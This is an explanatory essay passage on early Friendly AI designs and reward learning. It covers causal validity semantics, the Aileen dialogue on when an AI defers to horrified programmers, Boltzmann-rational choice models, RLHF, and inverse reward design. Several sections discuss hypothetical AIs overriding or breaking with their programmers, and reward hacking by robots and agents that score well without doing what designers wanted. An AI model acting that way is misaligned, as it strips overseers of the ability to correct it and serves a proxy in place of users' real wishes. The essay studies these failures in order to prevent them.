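### Extraneous causes

Shapers and anchors can repair a mistaken goal, but they do not help if the programmers built the goal system badly, or if shapers and anchors were themselves a bad idea. Yudkowsky proposes *causal validity semantics* for these errors, in which the AI examines the causes of both its design and its goals. According to Alex_Altair's summary, an AI needs causal validity semantics once it can conceive of a "philosophical crisis", Yudkowsky's term for a discovery that discredits much of the AI's basic philosophy.

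The underlying idea comes from ordinary planning. For example, an AI is typing the word "friendly", but after it types "f" and "r", something unplanned puts a "q" on the screen. Unless the AI has a specific reason to think "frqendly" is an improvement, it deletes the "q" and types "i", restoring the pattern that would have resulted without the interference.

Yudkowsky calls the source of the "q" an *extraneous cause*. Other examples are a bit of memory flipped by radiation, a programmer's typing error, and a faulty line of code. He also includes bad designs, where a programmer types exactly the code she meant to type but it does not do what she pictured. Something has still gone wrong between her intention and the AI's behavior.

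To say which causes deserve respect, Yudkowsky adds the *rule of derivative validity*, which is that effects cannot have greater validity than their causes. Set out in steps, the argument for self-correction is:

1. The AI's goals and its code are effects. Their causes run back through the programmers' keystrokes to the programmers' intentions, and from there to their personal philosophies.
2. An effect cannot be more valid than its cause.
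3. An extraneous cause has no validity to pass on, so the AI has no reason to preserve what it produced.
4. The architecture of the goal system belongs to the same chain of causes as the goals do.
5. Therefore, if the AI finds that an extraneous cause came between what its programmers were trying to create and what they created, it should rewrite the affected part, even if that part is the architecture.

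The first and fourth premises are facts about how software comes to exist. The second is an intuition that Yudkowsky finds in human thinking about morality and calls both powerful and "fundamentally flawed". The third needs a way to tell valid causes from extraneous ones, which physics does not provide. Yudkowsky points out that a complete causal history of the AI would go back to the Big Bang and include the evolution of life, the project's funders and everyone who chose not to interfere. The AI has to use its shapers to make the distinction, so an AI with bad shapers could repair the wrong things.

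If the programmers get "a horrible sinking sensation" about what they have built, the AI should understand that something is deeply wrong, even if nobody can name the fault. They could even tell it that they should never have given it causal validity semantics, and ideally it would rewrite itself to remove those semantics. If neither its goals nor its shapers settle a question, the AI should decide as its programmers would, or as a human with a sound philosophy would ask it to.

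Yudkowsky also applies the rule to an AI that comes to suspect its programmers are so catastrophically wrong about its purpose that it would do better without them. They cannot talk it out of this, because of the ceiling on trust. But the AI got its values from them, so a suspicion that discredits their whole philosophy also discredits the AI's own purposes, including any it might pursue alone. To break with them, it would need a purpose from another source, and it would have to explain what that source was. A flipped bit would not count as such a source, because the AI has no reason to think that a flipped bit means anything.

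Yudkowsky acknowledges that this reasoning would not persuade every possible mind. It works on an AI that already cares where its goals came from. He therefore wanted causal validity in place before the AI could modify itself. An AI that had to work out the idea later, from programmer statements alone, might give it only a 10% probability and have no other evidence that could ever raise that probability.

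### Renormalization

The rule of derivative validity has no starting point if it is applied without limit. The programmers' philosophies can be no more valid than whatever caused them, and those causes can be no more valid than their own causes. The chain eventually reaches a time before life on Earth, when nothing was valid. Yudkowsky accepts that an invalid cause must therefore have had a valid effect at some point. He considers preserving the rule by treating evolved minds as copies of some ideal, valid pattern, but then something would have to validate the pattern.

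The rule would stop eliminating values at some point if there were an objective morality, by which Yudkowsky means moral truths that one could prove without any moral premises. He leaves open whether there is one and wants the AI to cope either way. Without one, the rule defeats itself, because it eliminates every value, including whatever made the rule worth applying. He says he is "still slightly shaky" on what should follow.

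Instead of a starting point, he offers *renormalization*, in which the whole system judges its parts and its own causal history. The AI uses all its shapers together to examine each one, and removes or repairs those that fail. If someone slipped in the rule about surnames ending in "p", the AI would find no reason for it in the other shapers and would trace it back to interference.

This is circular, since the system is judging itself. Yudkowsky tries to separate harmless circularity from harmful circularity. He calls a rule that justifies itself circular logic, and says the AI should reject it. He accepts what he calls a circular dependency, in which deep principles support one another and none could stand alone. He also arranges the shapers in layers, so that shallow ones cannot influence deep ones. A moral rule placed in a shallow layer then cannot change the deeper layers in a way that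 protects it, as a human rationalization can.

A stable system is not necessarily a good one, because bad principles might support one another just as firmly and meet their own standards. Yudkowsky relies on the AI starting with certain attitudes, including a dislike of circular logic and a decision to absorb its programmers' philosophy and correct it. He also wants the final philosophy to rest on traits that nearly all humans share, so that it doesn't depend on the programmers' personalities. He expects that when wishes are combined across humanity, selfish ones will largely cancel because each centers on a different person, while altruistic ones will reinforce one another.

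His other argument for renormalization is that human philosophers already use their current views to correct their views, and have not found a better way. He did not think this was the best recommendation for the method, and as of April 2001 he called the whole conclusion "very tentative".

### Aileen and the horrified programmers

A year after publishing the design, Yudkowsky wrote a conversation to show how it should work. It appears in *Re: QUES: CFAI +* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message he sent to the SL4 mailing list on 23 June, answering a reader's questions. In the conversation, a programmer talks to an AI named Aileen about the failed goal systems in *Creating Friendly AI*, such as the one whose AI took "Love thy mommy and daddy" as an order to make copies. In every case the programmers are horrified, and the AI's structure prevents it from understanding what is missing.

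The programmer tells Aileen to treat such horror as a sign that an invalid cause has interfered with her design. Horror is only a sign, and preventing it isn't her purpose. For example, selfish programmers might build an AI that grew wiser than they were and became altruistic, then be horrified to learn that they would not be kings of the world. The AI should carry on despite their horror.

Aileen asks what makes the two situations different. The programmer answers that the selfish programmers would change their minds if they became more intelligent, whereas the programmers in the failed designs would still think the AI was mistaken. Aileen then asks what she should do if greater intelligence would make every human selfish. The programmer tells her to still respect all existing humans equally and to value people who don't yet exist, but is "highly tentative" about the second part. Here the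 programmer no longer relies on the test, but uses the values of present-day humans to reject what more intelligent humans would conclude.

Until Aileen is substantially more intelligent than a human, she should act as if horrified programmers are right and she is wrong. She should keep up this bias a little longer than seems necessary. The programmer's first reason is that a disagreement is at present more likely to be Aileen's error than the programmers'. The second is that if she defers to programmers who are wrong, someone can probably correct the mistake later, whereas refusing programmers who are right may do permanent damage.

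The second reason can be written as an inequality, although Yudkowsky does not do so. Let *p* be the probability that the programmers are right, *c* the cost of deferring when they are wrong, and *C* the cost of refusing when they are right. Aileen should defer whenever

p × C > (1 − p) × c.

If she is 99% sure that the programmers are wrong, *p* is 0.01, and she should still defer as long as *C* is more than 99 times *c*.

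Aileen objects that the AIs in the failed designs went wrong because of the foundations of their reasoning. With foundations like theirs, she would be so certain she was right that she would override the advice to defer. In terms of the inequality, *p* would be so close to zero that the difference in losses no longer mattered. She can help set up safeguards in advance, but she cannot guarantee that she would follow the advice when the time came unless she distorts the basic rules of reasoning to give it priority.

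The programmer first suggests that Aileen give every statement some chance of being wrong, since the world might have begun five minutes ago, with false memories. Aileen tries this and reports that it helps only a little. General doubt makes her less sure of everything but gives her no particular reason to side with the programmers.

Aileen accepts the next suggestion, which is that all her reasoning about the programmers' intentions depends on those intentions, including any reasoning that leads her to conclude they are wrong. If she has found a real mistake of theirs, she will probably still be able to see it after deferring to them for a while, so deferring does not destroy her ability to correct it. Aileen then concludes that if the programmers start contradicting what they once taught her about recognizing mistakes, simply to make her agree, they are more likely to be wrong, and agreeing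 may be the permanent error. The programmer says this is correct.

Yudkowsky wrote both parts, so Aileen's acceptance shows how an AI ought to respond but is not evidence that one would. The final answer also limits how far she should defer, because going along with the programmers is safe only while they leave her ability to recognize mistakes intact. An AI with faulty foundations might wrongly conclude that the programmers had begun to tamper with this ability, and refuse for that reason. The programmer also advises Aileen to report any such conflict as a probable flaw in her design, so that the team can rebuild her foundations.

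Yudkowsky also suggested testing copies of the AI on secure hardware until they failed, then teaching the original to recognize each failure. There was not yet an AI to try the design on, but he wrote that he felt "tentatively ready" to call it "structurally inescapable", meaning that the AI should be able to recognize anything he could imagine going wrong as an error by a fallible programmer.

### Fred and the two boxes

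Yudkowsky's next proposal centered on the test that the programmer gave Aileen, which was whether people would change their minds if they were more intelligent. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the proposal with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though he decides to take box A.

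The example has the same five parts as the 2001 correction scheme. Fred's request for box A is the mistaken statement, his wish for the diamond is the principle behind it, and his guess that the diamond is in box A is the factual error. Replacing the guess with the truth gives "Fred wants box B". This does not settle how to help him. A friend could tell Fred where the diamond is, hand him box B, move the diamond into box A, or let him choose badly and learn to be more careful.

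A second example involves more than correcting facts. Fred decides to murder Steve, claiming that Steve hurts people. An examination of Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and has made up the justification. It also shows that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. He hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and this wish will grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, he would be horrified at having wanted Steve dead. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

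The AI removes Fred's hatred as a motive because Fred's own standards reject it. If Fred approved of his hatred, the AI would have no such grounds for removing it. Yudkowsky also places the murder example at a greater *distance* from the actual person than the diamond example. He measures distance by how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person who is supposed to have it. An extrapolated wish should carry less weight as distance increases, especially if it asks for something positive. A warning from a distant future self that people will regret something should keep more of its weight.

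The full proposal applies this method to everyone, so the programmers' own mistakes become one case among billions. An AI would work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together, and would act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted rules that would still work if he had made errors he could not see in himself, so he asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers who sincerely feared getting an AI wrong, and resolved to follow it himself.

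Renormalization also appears in this essay. The programmers supply only a first procedure for extrapolating wishes, and its most important task is to determine what procedure people would want instead. Yudkowsky writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so the first procedure has to work well enough to do this. He also limits the circularity more clearly than in 2001. People can ask what definition of wisdom they would choose if they knew more and thought faster, and then let that better-informed self choose the next definition. They can't ask what definition they would choose if they were wiser, because that question already uses the word being defined.

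Yudkowsky conceded that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standard. This shows the weakness of renormalization most clearly, since a system can be stable and its conclusions can still depend on where it began. He would accept any of these outcomes that gave people a good place to live. He also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no before the AI was started permanently.

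### What became of the design

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky judged that he had not come close to getting his earlier Friendliness theory right on the first try, though he could see the foundations of extrapolated volition in it. He also recalled inventing "silly names" because he did not know the standard ones. In the thread *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, one reader found that the document lacked mathematical rigor, while another reported that some people at the institute thought it made important points found nowhere else.

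The idea of tracing a statement back to its cause outlasted the 2001 terminology. A commenter in the forum thread *Is designing “consider the designer’s ideals” in an AI difficult?* quotes a later post by Yudkowsky on building an AI that does what is right. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI's chain of causes should start with the state of human brains, which the AI would either scan or infer very precisely from behavior.

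Yudkowsky never implemented the 2001 design. *Creating Friendly AI* describes research systems of this kind as something people would build in a year or two. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recounts that in late 2002, a few months after the Aileen message, he looked back at his AI proposals from 1997 and realized how badly they would have turned out. He had no code to run, and he decided he was not ready to write any. He faults himself for not stopping in 2001, when he knew Friendliness was a problem but did not yet feel that failure was a real possibility.

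## The Boltzmann model of noisy human choice

In Yudkowsky's example of the 100,000 worlds, each kind of programmer error has its own probability, and someone has to supply every figure. That is manageable when a programmer has three possible responses to one question. A machine that watches people choose among thousands of paths or millions of sentences needs a rule that generates the probabilities. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) commonly use the *Boltzmann model*:

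P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here "value" is how much the person values the option, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The *rationality parameter* β sets how strongly choices follow value. Dividing each option's exp(β × value) by the total across all options makes the probabilities add up to one. A person who chooses this way is *Boltzmann-rational*, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used an expression of the same form for the energies of particles.

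Suppose one option is worth 1 and another is worth 0. If β is 0, value has no influence and the person picks each option with probability 50%. If β is 1, the person picks the better option with probability e/(e + 1), or 73.1%. If β is 5, that probability rises to 99.3%. As β increases, behavior approaches the perfect choice that Ng and Russell assumed in 2000.

### Deriving the formula from hidden influences

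Economists derive the formula from a *random utility model*. A person gives option i a total value of vᵢ + εᵢ, where vᵢ is the part an observer is trying to learn and εᵢ is a shock the observer cannot see, such as a passing mood. The person picks the option with the highest total.

Assume that the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, also known as the type 1 extreme value distribution. The probability that a shock falls below x is then exp(−exp(−βx)), so a larger β means smaller shocks. The derivation has four steps:

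1. Suppose option i receives the shock x. It beats option j if j's shock is below x + vᵢ − vⱼ. Writing t for exp(−βx), the probability of this is exp(−t × exp(β(vⱼ − vᵢ))).
2. Because the shocks are independent, the probability that option i beats all its rivals is the product of these terms.
3. The quantity t is itself random, with density exp(−t). Averaging the product over all values of t gives ∫ exp(−t × S) dt = 1/S, where S is the sum of exp(β(vⱼ − vᵢ)) over all options, including i.
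4. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(βvᵢ) gives

P(i) = exp(βvᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βvⱼ).

The Gumbel distribution is convenient. Rawat and Rust call it restrictive, but point out that other natural choices, such as the normal distribution, give no such simple expression and require far more computation.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, gives another justification, which builds on Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose an observer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Of the distributions that fit this fact, the Boltzmann distribution assumes the least about anything else, and each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β. In the two-option example, an average shortfall of 0.269 corresponds to β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.0067 to β = 5.

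These two justifications differ on whether the person makes mistakes. In the economists' version, the person knows the shocks and always picks the best option, and the choices look random only to the observer. In the satisficing version, the person sometimes picks a worse option. Suppose a walker crosses lava one day in a hundred. She may be distracted that day, or she may have a reason nobody else can see. A robot that held her back would help her in the first case and frustrate her in the second, but the formula gives the crossing the same probability in both.

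### From psychology to inverse reinforcement learning

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the rule in 1959 by assuming that adding an option does not change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the existing ones. Someone who chooses one path twice as often as another will still do so when offered a third. The economist Daniel McFadden connected the rule to random utility in 1973 and used it to estimate preferences from single choices. In 1987 John Rust extended the method to sequences of choices, where the value of an action includes what the person expects to gain from it later.

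Under Luce's assumption, if two paths are equally good, the model predicts that people will take each one half the time. If someone then divides one path into two identical lanes, the model predicts that each lane and the other path will get a third of the traffic. The undivided path loses traffic even though it hasn't changed, because each lane now receives its own independent shock.

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir used the Boltzmann rule as the likelihood in Bayesian IRL. Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the rule differently in 2008. Their method, *maximum entropy IRL*, describes demonstrations by their average features and looks for the most random behavior that reproduces those averages. The resulting policy has the Boltzmann form. According to Rawat and Rust, it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a test sample of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh.

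Rawat and Rust show that a 2010 version of maximum entropy IRL is mathematically equivalent to Rust's econometric model with Gumbel shocks. The two models give the same choice probabilities and compute the value of a situation using the same equations. Their survey uses β for the *discount factor*, which sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later. It uses σ for the scale of the shocks, so the rationality parameter is 1/σ.

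Bayesian IRL is slightly different because it assumes people may err at each step, but computes the value of each action as if they would make no errors afterward. Suppose a left turn leads to one path, a right turn leads to a junction with two more, and all three paths are equally good. Bayesian IRL predicts that people will turn left half the time, so the left path will get 50% of the traffic and each of the others 25%. Maximum entropy IRL predicts that each path will get a third. If people use the three paths equally, an observer using Bayesian IRL will wrongly conclude that they prefer the paths on the right.

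### What the model counts as a mistake

If we read the formula as a model of error, a mistake means choosing an option with less value than another available option. The formula implies three things about mistakes.

Mistakes are independent because each choice has new shocks. If the value gap is 1 and β is 1, a single choice between two options is wrong 26.9% of the time, but the option picked most often in eleven choices is wrong about 5% of the time.

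Mistakes are also rarer when more is at stake. With β still at 1, the chance of picking the worse of two options falls from 26.9% when they differ in value by 1 to 0.67% when they differ by 5. But in Yudkowsky's table, programmers give no warning for 9% of unFriendly actions, whether the harm would be slight or enormous.

If β isn't negative, a person choosing between two options is never more likely to pick the worse one. With many options, though, a person can still usually choose badly. If one option is worth 1 and ninety-nine others are worth 0, a person with β = 1 picks the best one only 2.7% of the time. It is still the most likely single choice, so an observer with enough data could identify it.

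If raters consistently favor the worse of two answers, the model will treat that answer as the better one. But in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) reduce the influence of suspect comparisons by giving them a lower β.

### Why choices reveal only β times reward

Taking the logarithm of the odds between two options A and B gives

ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β × (value of A − value of B).

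An observer can estimate the left side by counting choices. The right side contains β and the value gap only as a product, so the observer cannot separate them. A person with β = 1 and a value gap of 2 chooses the better option 88.1% of the time, and so does a person with β = 2 and a gap of 1. Adding the same amount to the value of every option also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between values.

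In the earlier example, the walker takes the long path ninety-nine times and crosses the lava once by mistake. If the walker chose perfectly, the lava penalty c would have to be exactly 2. Under the Boltzmann model, the value gap is c − 2, so β × (c − 2) = ln 99, or about 4.6. The walker's choices are therefore equally consistent with a penalty of 2.9 if β is 5, a penalty of 6.6 if β is 1, and the true penalty of 20 if β is about 0.26.

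An observer who already knew the value gap between two paths without lava could measure β by watching the same walker choose between them. If the gap were 2 points and she took the better path 62.5% of the time, β would be about 0.26. But the observer would need to have learned the 2-point gap from something other than her choices.

For many purposes the scale of the rewards doesn't matter, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. Researchers therefore often fix β at 1, which means the learned rewards are scaled by the person's actual β. The scale matters when a machine weighs the learned reward against something measured in other units, or combines evidence from people with different values of β, since a wrong β then gives some of that evidence too much weight.

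### Learning from pairs of options

Chatbot developers use the Boltzmann model in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two outputs and say which is better. Developers fit a *reward model* to predict these answers, then use reinforcement learning to train another model to produce outputs with high predicted reward.

For two outputs with rewards r_A and r_B, the Boltzmann formula is

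P(A preferred to B) = exp(βr_A) / (exp(βr_A) + exp(βr_B)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βr_A) gives the pairwise form:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))).

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The Elo system in chess uses the same idea to predict how often one player will beat another from the difference in their ratings. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so with β = 1 a reward gap of 1 is comparable to about 174 Elo points.

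The program fits the reward model by adjusting its rewards to make the observed answers as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing the *cross-entropy loss*, which is −ln(p) for an answer to which the model gave probability p, measured in *nats*. With a reward gap of 1 in favor of A and β = 1, the loss is 0.31 nats for the answer "A" and 1.31 nats for the answer "B".

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this approach to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and typically answered within three to five seconds. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal or say that they couldn't compare them. The program counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs the contractors couldn't compare. A simulated robot learned to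 do a backflip from about an hour of human time, although nobody knew how to write a reward function for a backflip by hand.

### A constant rate of careless answers

The pairwise model implies that people almost never make mistakes when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this of their raters. Someone who presses the wrong key will do so just as often when one clip is obviously better. In 2017 they therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers uniformly at random. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so with β = 1 the model becomes

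P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) + 0.05.

The change has little effect when two clips are close in reward, but a large one when they are far apart. Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 10:

| | Plain model | With 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rater prefers B | about 0.005% | about 5% |
| Cost of one such answer | 10 nats | 3 nats |
| Reduction in that cost if the gap shrinks from 10 to 9 | about 1 nat | about 0.001 nats |

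The last row shows how strongly a single wrong answer affects the fit. Under the plain model, reducing the gap from 10 to 9 raises the log-likelihood of that answer by almost a full nat, so one slip pushes the program strongly towards revising a sound estimate. Under the mixture, the same change gains almost nothing, because careless answering already explains the slip.

The difference also appears when raters compare the same pair many times. If they choose A ninety-nine times and B once, the plain model fits best with a gap of ln 99, or about 4.6. Under the mixture, each answer has at least a 5% chance of going against the better clip, however large the gap, so one choice of B in a hundred does not limit the fitted gap.

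A constant error rate also limits how much the program can learn from any one answer. The most favorable odds are 0.95 to 0.05, so a single answer can shift the odds between "A is better" and "B is better" by a factor of at most 19. This limit is weaker than the ceiling on trust that Yudkowsky described, because the careless answers are independent. Two agreeing answers can shift the odds by a factor of 361, and further answers can bring the program's confidence arbitrarily close to certainty.

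### Reward-rational choice

A reward function assigns numbers to a robot's behavior, but people often communicate through words or gestures, which have no reward of their own. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* extends the Boltzmann model to these cases. Jeon, Milli and Dragan describe each piece of feedback using a *choice set*, which contains everything the person could have done instead, and a *grounding function*, which links each of those options to robot behavior. If ψ is the grounding function and r is the reward function, the probability that a person chooses option c is

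P(c | r) ∝ exp(β × expected reward of ψ(c)).

In a *demonstration*, the person chooses among complete paths, or trajectories, and the grounding function leaves each one unchanged. Demonstrations can therefore reveal more than comparisons. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a goal without crossing a rug. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, their answer shows what they think of the rug but nothing about the goal. Demonstrating a path to the goal also gives evidence that they want the robot to get there, because they could have chosen a path that ends elsewhere.

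In a physical *correction*, a person chooses how to push the robot's arm while it is moving. The grounding function shifts the robot's original path by the push at that moment and spreads the change smoothly over the moments before and after, keeping both ends fixed. A push away from the rug suggests that the person dislikes the robot crossing it. Because no push changes the endpoint, this kind of correction provides no information about the goal.

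For a *spoken instruction*, the choice set contains the sentences the person might have said. The grounding function maps each sentence to all the paths consistent with it, each equally likely. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by staying still, but a person who wanted that would probably have said so.

The formula reproduces this inference. In an example with invented numbers, a person wants the robot either to stay still or to cross by a bridge, and gets a value of 1 if it does so and 0 otherwise. The person can say "stay still" or "keep out of the water". The second instruction allows both actions, so its expected value is 0.5 whichever one the person wants. "Stay still" has a value of 1 for someone who wants stillness and 0 for someone who wants a crossing. With β = 5, a person who wants stillness says "keep out of the water" only 7.6% of the time, and a person who wants a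 crossing says it 92.4% of the time. If both wishes were equally likely beforehand, a robot that hears this instruction can infer a 92.4% chance that the person wants it to cross, whereas a literal reading would leave the odds even.

Linguists call this kind of inference *pragmatic*, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan describe their treatment of language as equivalent to the *rational speech acts* model. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), which applies that model to computer alerts in an urgent task, writes the listener's half as

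L(meaning | words) ∝ S(words | meaning) × P(meaning).

Here S is the probability that a speaker with that meaning would choose those words. This is Bayes' rule with S as the observation model. The speaker also weighs the effort each utterance takes, so if a full explanation would take a long time, its absence is only weak evidence that the speaker had nothing more to say.

Other kinds of feedback can be modeled the same way. A person who switches a robot off has chosen its path up to that moment, followed by standing still, over the path it was about to take. An untrodden carpet is also evidence of what people want, since they must have walked around it. When a robot receives several kinds of feedback, it can multiply their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind. In a simulation on grid maps, demonstrations were most informative at the start, and comparisons became more useful later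 for refining what the robot had learned.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward. A person with a false belief may demonstrate the wrong path, describe it in words and push the robot back onto it. The product would treat this one error as three independent errors. The assumed choice set can also be wrong. Jeon, Milli and Dragan acknowledge that the robot never observes the options in an implicit choice and may assume options that the person didn't consider.

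*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the framework to express demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and shutdowns when selecting which feedback to give a learner. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) proposes replacing the choice sets with partial rankings of behavior. Its method keeps the rankings from different kinds of feedback separate, which avoids problems when they form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. But the method doesn't cover physical corrections or spoken instructions.

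A single β also implies that a person attends equally well to everything that matters. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead gives each feature of a task its own β. In one example, a person teaching a robot to carry coffee keeps the cup away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to a human. Setting β to 0 for a feature means that the person ignored it, so the demonstrations give no evidence about how much the person values it. The robot then asks about the neglected features and tells the person what to focus on. In simulations with few questions, starting from this account of what the person had neglected improved on a standard method by up to 30.8%. In a user study, the robot's revised starting beliefs and its explanations of what to focus on both helped.

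### Inverse reward design

The closest counterpart to a mistaken programmer statement in this literature is a reward function that someone writes by hand. *Inverse reward design* is the method that kept Alice's robot out of the lava by reading her rule in light of the map for which she wrote it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express this as a likelihood:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

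w̃ and w\* are the written and true rewards, each a list of weights on features such as grass or lava. M̃ is the training environment the designer had in mind. ξ is the path the robot takes there when it follows the written reward, and φ(ξ) counts the features along that path. The expression in brackets therefore measures how well the robot's behavior in training serves the designer's true wishes. In reward-rational choice terms, the designer chooses among all the rewards she could have written, and the grounding function maps each one to the behavior it produces in training.

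In the lava example, suppose Alice could have written only two rules, one with a 20-point lava penalty and one without, and that the robot follows either rule perfectly. On her lava-free training map, she is equally likely to write either rule, which is why leaving out the penalty left the probability that she minds lava at 50%.

The omission would have been almost conclusive evidence that the designer doesn't mind lava if her training map had contained the fork between the long path and the lava. She would have seen the rule without a penalty send the robot across the lava. If she minds lava, the lava path is worth −13 to her and the long path is worth 5, so with β = 1 she would write that rule about once in 66 million cases. If she doesn't mind lava, she would write it 88% of the time.

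The result also depends on how competent the robot assumes Alice is. With β = 0.1, the omission on the map with lava only lowers the probability that she minds from 50% to about 21%. The long path is the better choice whenever that probability exceeds 10%, so the robot would still avoid the lava.

Calculating this likelihood is difficult in larger problems, because the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under every rule the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of alternative rules. The other solves the training problem with the written reward, treats the resulting behavior as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary IRL on those imaginary demonstrations. More confidence in the designer means a higher β, and so more imaginary demonstrations.

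The robot also has to account for its uncertainty when it acts. Maximizing expected reward doesn't do this, because it is the same as planning with the average of the possible rewards. The researchers had the robot sample plausible reward functions and choose the path that did best under the least favorable ones. In their main tests, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map added 5% lava.

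Another experiment tested *reward hacking*, in which a robot scores well on the written reward without doing what the designer wanted. The robot had two sensors that agreed during training, but in the test some squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took the written reward literally could head for these squares, while one that used inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors recognized. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into known categories. For the literal robot, this was because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target. The robot that used inverse reward design had a harder inference problem, because it had to infer both a reward that matched the training behavior and how uncertain that reward was, from behavior planned on terrain the classifier had already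 sorted.

This approach resembles Yudkowsky's five-step correction. Alice's rule is the mistaken statement, her true reward is the principle behind it, and her expectation of grass and dirt is the factual error. When the robot encounters lava, it learns that this expectation was false and which part of the rule to distrust. Unlike Yudkowsky's AI, it does not replace the rule with a definite new one, because nothing Alice wrote shows what she thinks of lava.

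The method can detect this particular error because the researchers built it into the likelihood. They acknowledge that their model treats a designer's errors as independent and leaves out systematic bias. They also note that a cautious robot will avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava, and suggest that the robot ask the designer instead. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed this idea by having the designer answer a series of questions comparing possible reward functions.

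### Work on written rewards since 2025

Some recent methods keep the cautious planning but use different evidence. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner that has a single expert demonstration and the reward of every tile on a map except one. If it plans with the average of its beliefs, it crosses the unknown tile, because that route has an estimated value of 8.0 and the alternative 5.2. If it subtracts two standard deviations to allow for uncertainty, the value of the risky route drops to 2.7 and it goes around. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible written rewards, those sufficiently correlated with the true one, without inferring anything about the designer.

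Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well where the designer tested it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, drop this assumption. One of their examples is a reward for high average speed on a highway, which can lead cars to block the on-ramps so that traffic already on the road moves faster. Their method keeps the written reward and adds a correction:

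repaired reward = written reward + correction

The method learns the correction by comparing behavior under the current reward with the behavior of a separate reference policy. It is designed to leave the written reward unchanged where it ranks two behaviors correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the method generally lowers the score of the worse behavior instead of raising the score of the better one, on the assumption that designers usually err by rewarding something too much.

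On reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons to reach high performance than methods that learned a reward from scratch. The preference labels came from the Bradley-Terry model, so the simulated raters erred in the way the method assumes. The results show that a flawed written reward can be a useful starting point, but the experiments didn't test the method on people who make other kinds of mistakes.

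Researchers also disagree about where errors in written rewards come from. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, given the true reward, the written one is statistically independent of the environment, so the environment gives no evidence about which parts of the written reward to doubt. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes the error to lack of time. The designers it describes could in principle write down their preferences correctly with enough time, but until then they are uncertain which version is right, which the paper calls *specification uncertainty*. In Alice's case, more time would help only if it led her to think of lava.

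*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the distinction between written and intended rewards to the instructions that people type to AI agents, treating the prompt as the written reward and what the user actually wants as the intended one. The gap between them includes unstated requirements, constraints the user took for granted, and alternatives the user had already rejected without recording why. Alice's robot can use inverse reward design to interpret her rule because it has her training map. To interpret a prompt the same way, an agent would need to know what situation the user had in mind while typing, and there is often no record of that.

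## Biases and false beliefs that random noise does not describe

The Boltzmann model can explain an occasional bad choice between two options, but a program that uses it will mistake a habitual error for a preference.

Suppose answer A is better by the raters' own values, but they choose B three times in four. The odds in favor of B are 3 to 1, so with β = 1 the program estimates that B is better by ln 3, or about 1.10. The 95% margin of error shrinks from about ±0.45 after 100 comparisons to about ±0.05 after 10,000, but the estimate still has the wrong sign. Another value of β would change the size of the estimate but not its sign. Allowing for careless answers doesn't correct the sign either, because careless raters pick A and B equally often.

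Raters can produce this result without influencing one another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) lets the value gap depend on the rater's state, such as being rested or under strain. The reward model then fits the choice probabilities averaged across states. If one state is persistently common and pushes judgments in one direction, its effect doesn't average out, even when each rater's state is independent of the others'.

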